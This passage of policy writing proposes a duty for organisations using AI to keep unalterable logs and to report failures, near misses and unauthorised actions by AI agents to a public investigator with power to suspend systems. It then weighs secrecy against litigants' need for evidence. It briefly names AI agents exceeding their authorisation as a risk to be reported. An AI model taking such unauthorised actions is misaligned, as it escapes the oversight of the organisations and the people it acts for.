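A duty to report serious failures and near misses would meet that description. Every organisation that uses AI to make important decisions about people, or lets AI agents act on its behalf, would have to keep logs that neither it nor the software could alter. It would also have to report unauthorised actions by agents and large differences in error rates between groups to a public investigator, who could demand records and suspend the system. Rejected applicants would have a way to uncover patterns they cannot see from their own cases.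 The duty would also give people worried about losing control of AI early warnings and an institution with practice in stopping systems over their owners' objections.

The two groups might still disagree about secrecy. Companies would probably report more near misses if nobody could use the reports against them in court, which would suit people mainly interested in early warnings. But applicants and patients need evidence for their lawsuits. The law could protect the company's report but leave the underlying logs available to courts. Reporting a failure would then neither create new evidence against the company nor hide existing evidence.
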